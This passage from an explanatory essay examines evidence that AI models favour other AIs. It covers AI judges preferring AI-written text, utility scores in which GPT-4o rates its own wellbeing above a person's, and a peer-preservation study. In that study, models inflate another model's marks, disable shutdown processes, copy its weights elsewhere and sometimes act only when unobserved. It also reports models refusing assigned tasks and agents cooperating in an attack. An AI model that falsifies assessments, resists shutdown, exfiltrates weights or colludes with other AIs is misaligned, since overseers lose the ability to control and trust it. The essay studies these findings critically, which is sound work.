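| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human judges matter because the AI's descriptions might have been better. For papers and films, people also preferred the AI's descriptions, so quality may explain part of the result. But people preferred the human descriptions of products, while GPT-4 strongly preferred its own. There were only 13 judges, however, and others might have chosen differently. Models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

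Nobody told the models who wrote each text, so loyalty is an unlikely explanation. A model may automatically favour the kind of prose it produces.

People could still lose out if companies use AI to screen job applications or choose suppliers. Someone who writes their own application may do worse than someone who pays for an AI to write it, and Laurito and his colleagues warn that this could disadvantage people who can't afford such help. This would be discrimination without hostility, and it would benefit anyone who used the same writing tool.

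### What models say lives are worth

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed models many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life, and asked which they preferred. They then calculated scores for the outcomes that best explained each model's answers. More capable models answered more consistently, which the researchers took as a sign that values were emerging as the models improved.

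According to these scores, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people. It also appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The last result is a reason to be careful with the others. OpenAI, an American company, had no reason to teach its model that Americans matter less, and it is hard to see what GPT-4o would gain from believing it. The ratio may reflect some pattern in its training, or it may come partly from the method. The researchers made the model choose between two outcomes, so it could not say that it valued people equally or refuse to rank them. They also calculated the exchange rates from curves fitted to many answers, which can turn a slight and fairly arbitrary tendency to pick one country over another into a large difference in the calculated value of a life.

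Consistent answers to a questionnaire may also have little to do with behaviour. The model trained on the shipping charter endorsed it in conversation and then chose the more profitable ships. GPT-4o might similarly rank an AI above a person in its answers but protect the person if it had to act. These results are a good reason to test how models act when the interests of people and AIs conflict, but they don't show that GPT-4o would harm anyone to help an AI.

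### Protecting other models

Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would act to protect other AIs. Kahn described their first results, from seven models, in April 2026. A later version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), added Claude Opus 4.5.

In the experiments, a model worked for a fictional AI company and had to assess another model or manage that model's weight files. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The prompt described the two models' past interactions but included no instruction to protect the other model.

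All the models sometimes protected the other model by raising its marks, interfering with the shutdown process, or copying its weights to another machine. Some did this only when they thought nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process in 99.7 per cent of trials in which it had got on well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. The models also protected ones they had got on badly with, though much less often.

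Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly to carry out tasks that would lead to the other model's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Open refusal is less of a threat than secretly falsifying records to protect the other model, even if both come from the same sympathies.

Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more when it knew about another model. It disabled its own shutdown process in 31 per cent of trials when it knew about the other model and in 1 per cent when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, the other model would lose its partner. A stable wish to survive should not depend so heavily on knowing about another model, but a character in a story about friendship might well behave this way.

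These results don't fit ordinary instrumental conflict, because protecting the other model didn't help with the assigned task and often meant failing it. They don't suggest malice either, since nobody's suffering was the aim. Dawn Song, who led the research, says her team doesn't know the cause. Its possible explanations include role-playing, patterns copied from the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for keeping models running. Claude's behaviour may have a more specific source. Kahn notes that Anthropic says, in the document describing Claude's intended character, that it will try to preserve the weights of its old models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is bad.

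Song's prompts did not stress the importance of reaching a goal, so the criticism of the blackmail experiment doesn't apply. But they did give the models a relationship, and by Gerson and Aditya's standards, a file describing a trusted partner who is about to be shut down could be a hint about how the story should go. The researchers reduced one worry about realism by repeating the weight-copying test with software that companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights.

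DeepMind's honeypot tests and Song's study both used Gemini models. The models schemed unprompted very often in Song's invented company but did not in Google's ordinary codebases. The two teams looked for different things, and a coding task doesn't usually involve an AI friend in danger. If that explains the difference, concern for other AIs depends strongly on the situation, as the imitation explanation predicts.

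The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that agents will help one another, because the agents found one another without researchers introducing them. Most of them ran on the same model and had the same goal, which made cooperation useful. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations. This training could explain much of the cooperation, though METR did not investigate it.

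None of this shows that models value AIs more than people. A model that falsifies an assessment to save another AI might be protecting whoever is about to lose out, and might do the same for a human employee. Song's team had not tested this when Kahn interviewed her. An experiment could do so by keeping the job, the past relationship and the threatened dismissal the same, and changing only whether the colleague is a person or an AI.
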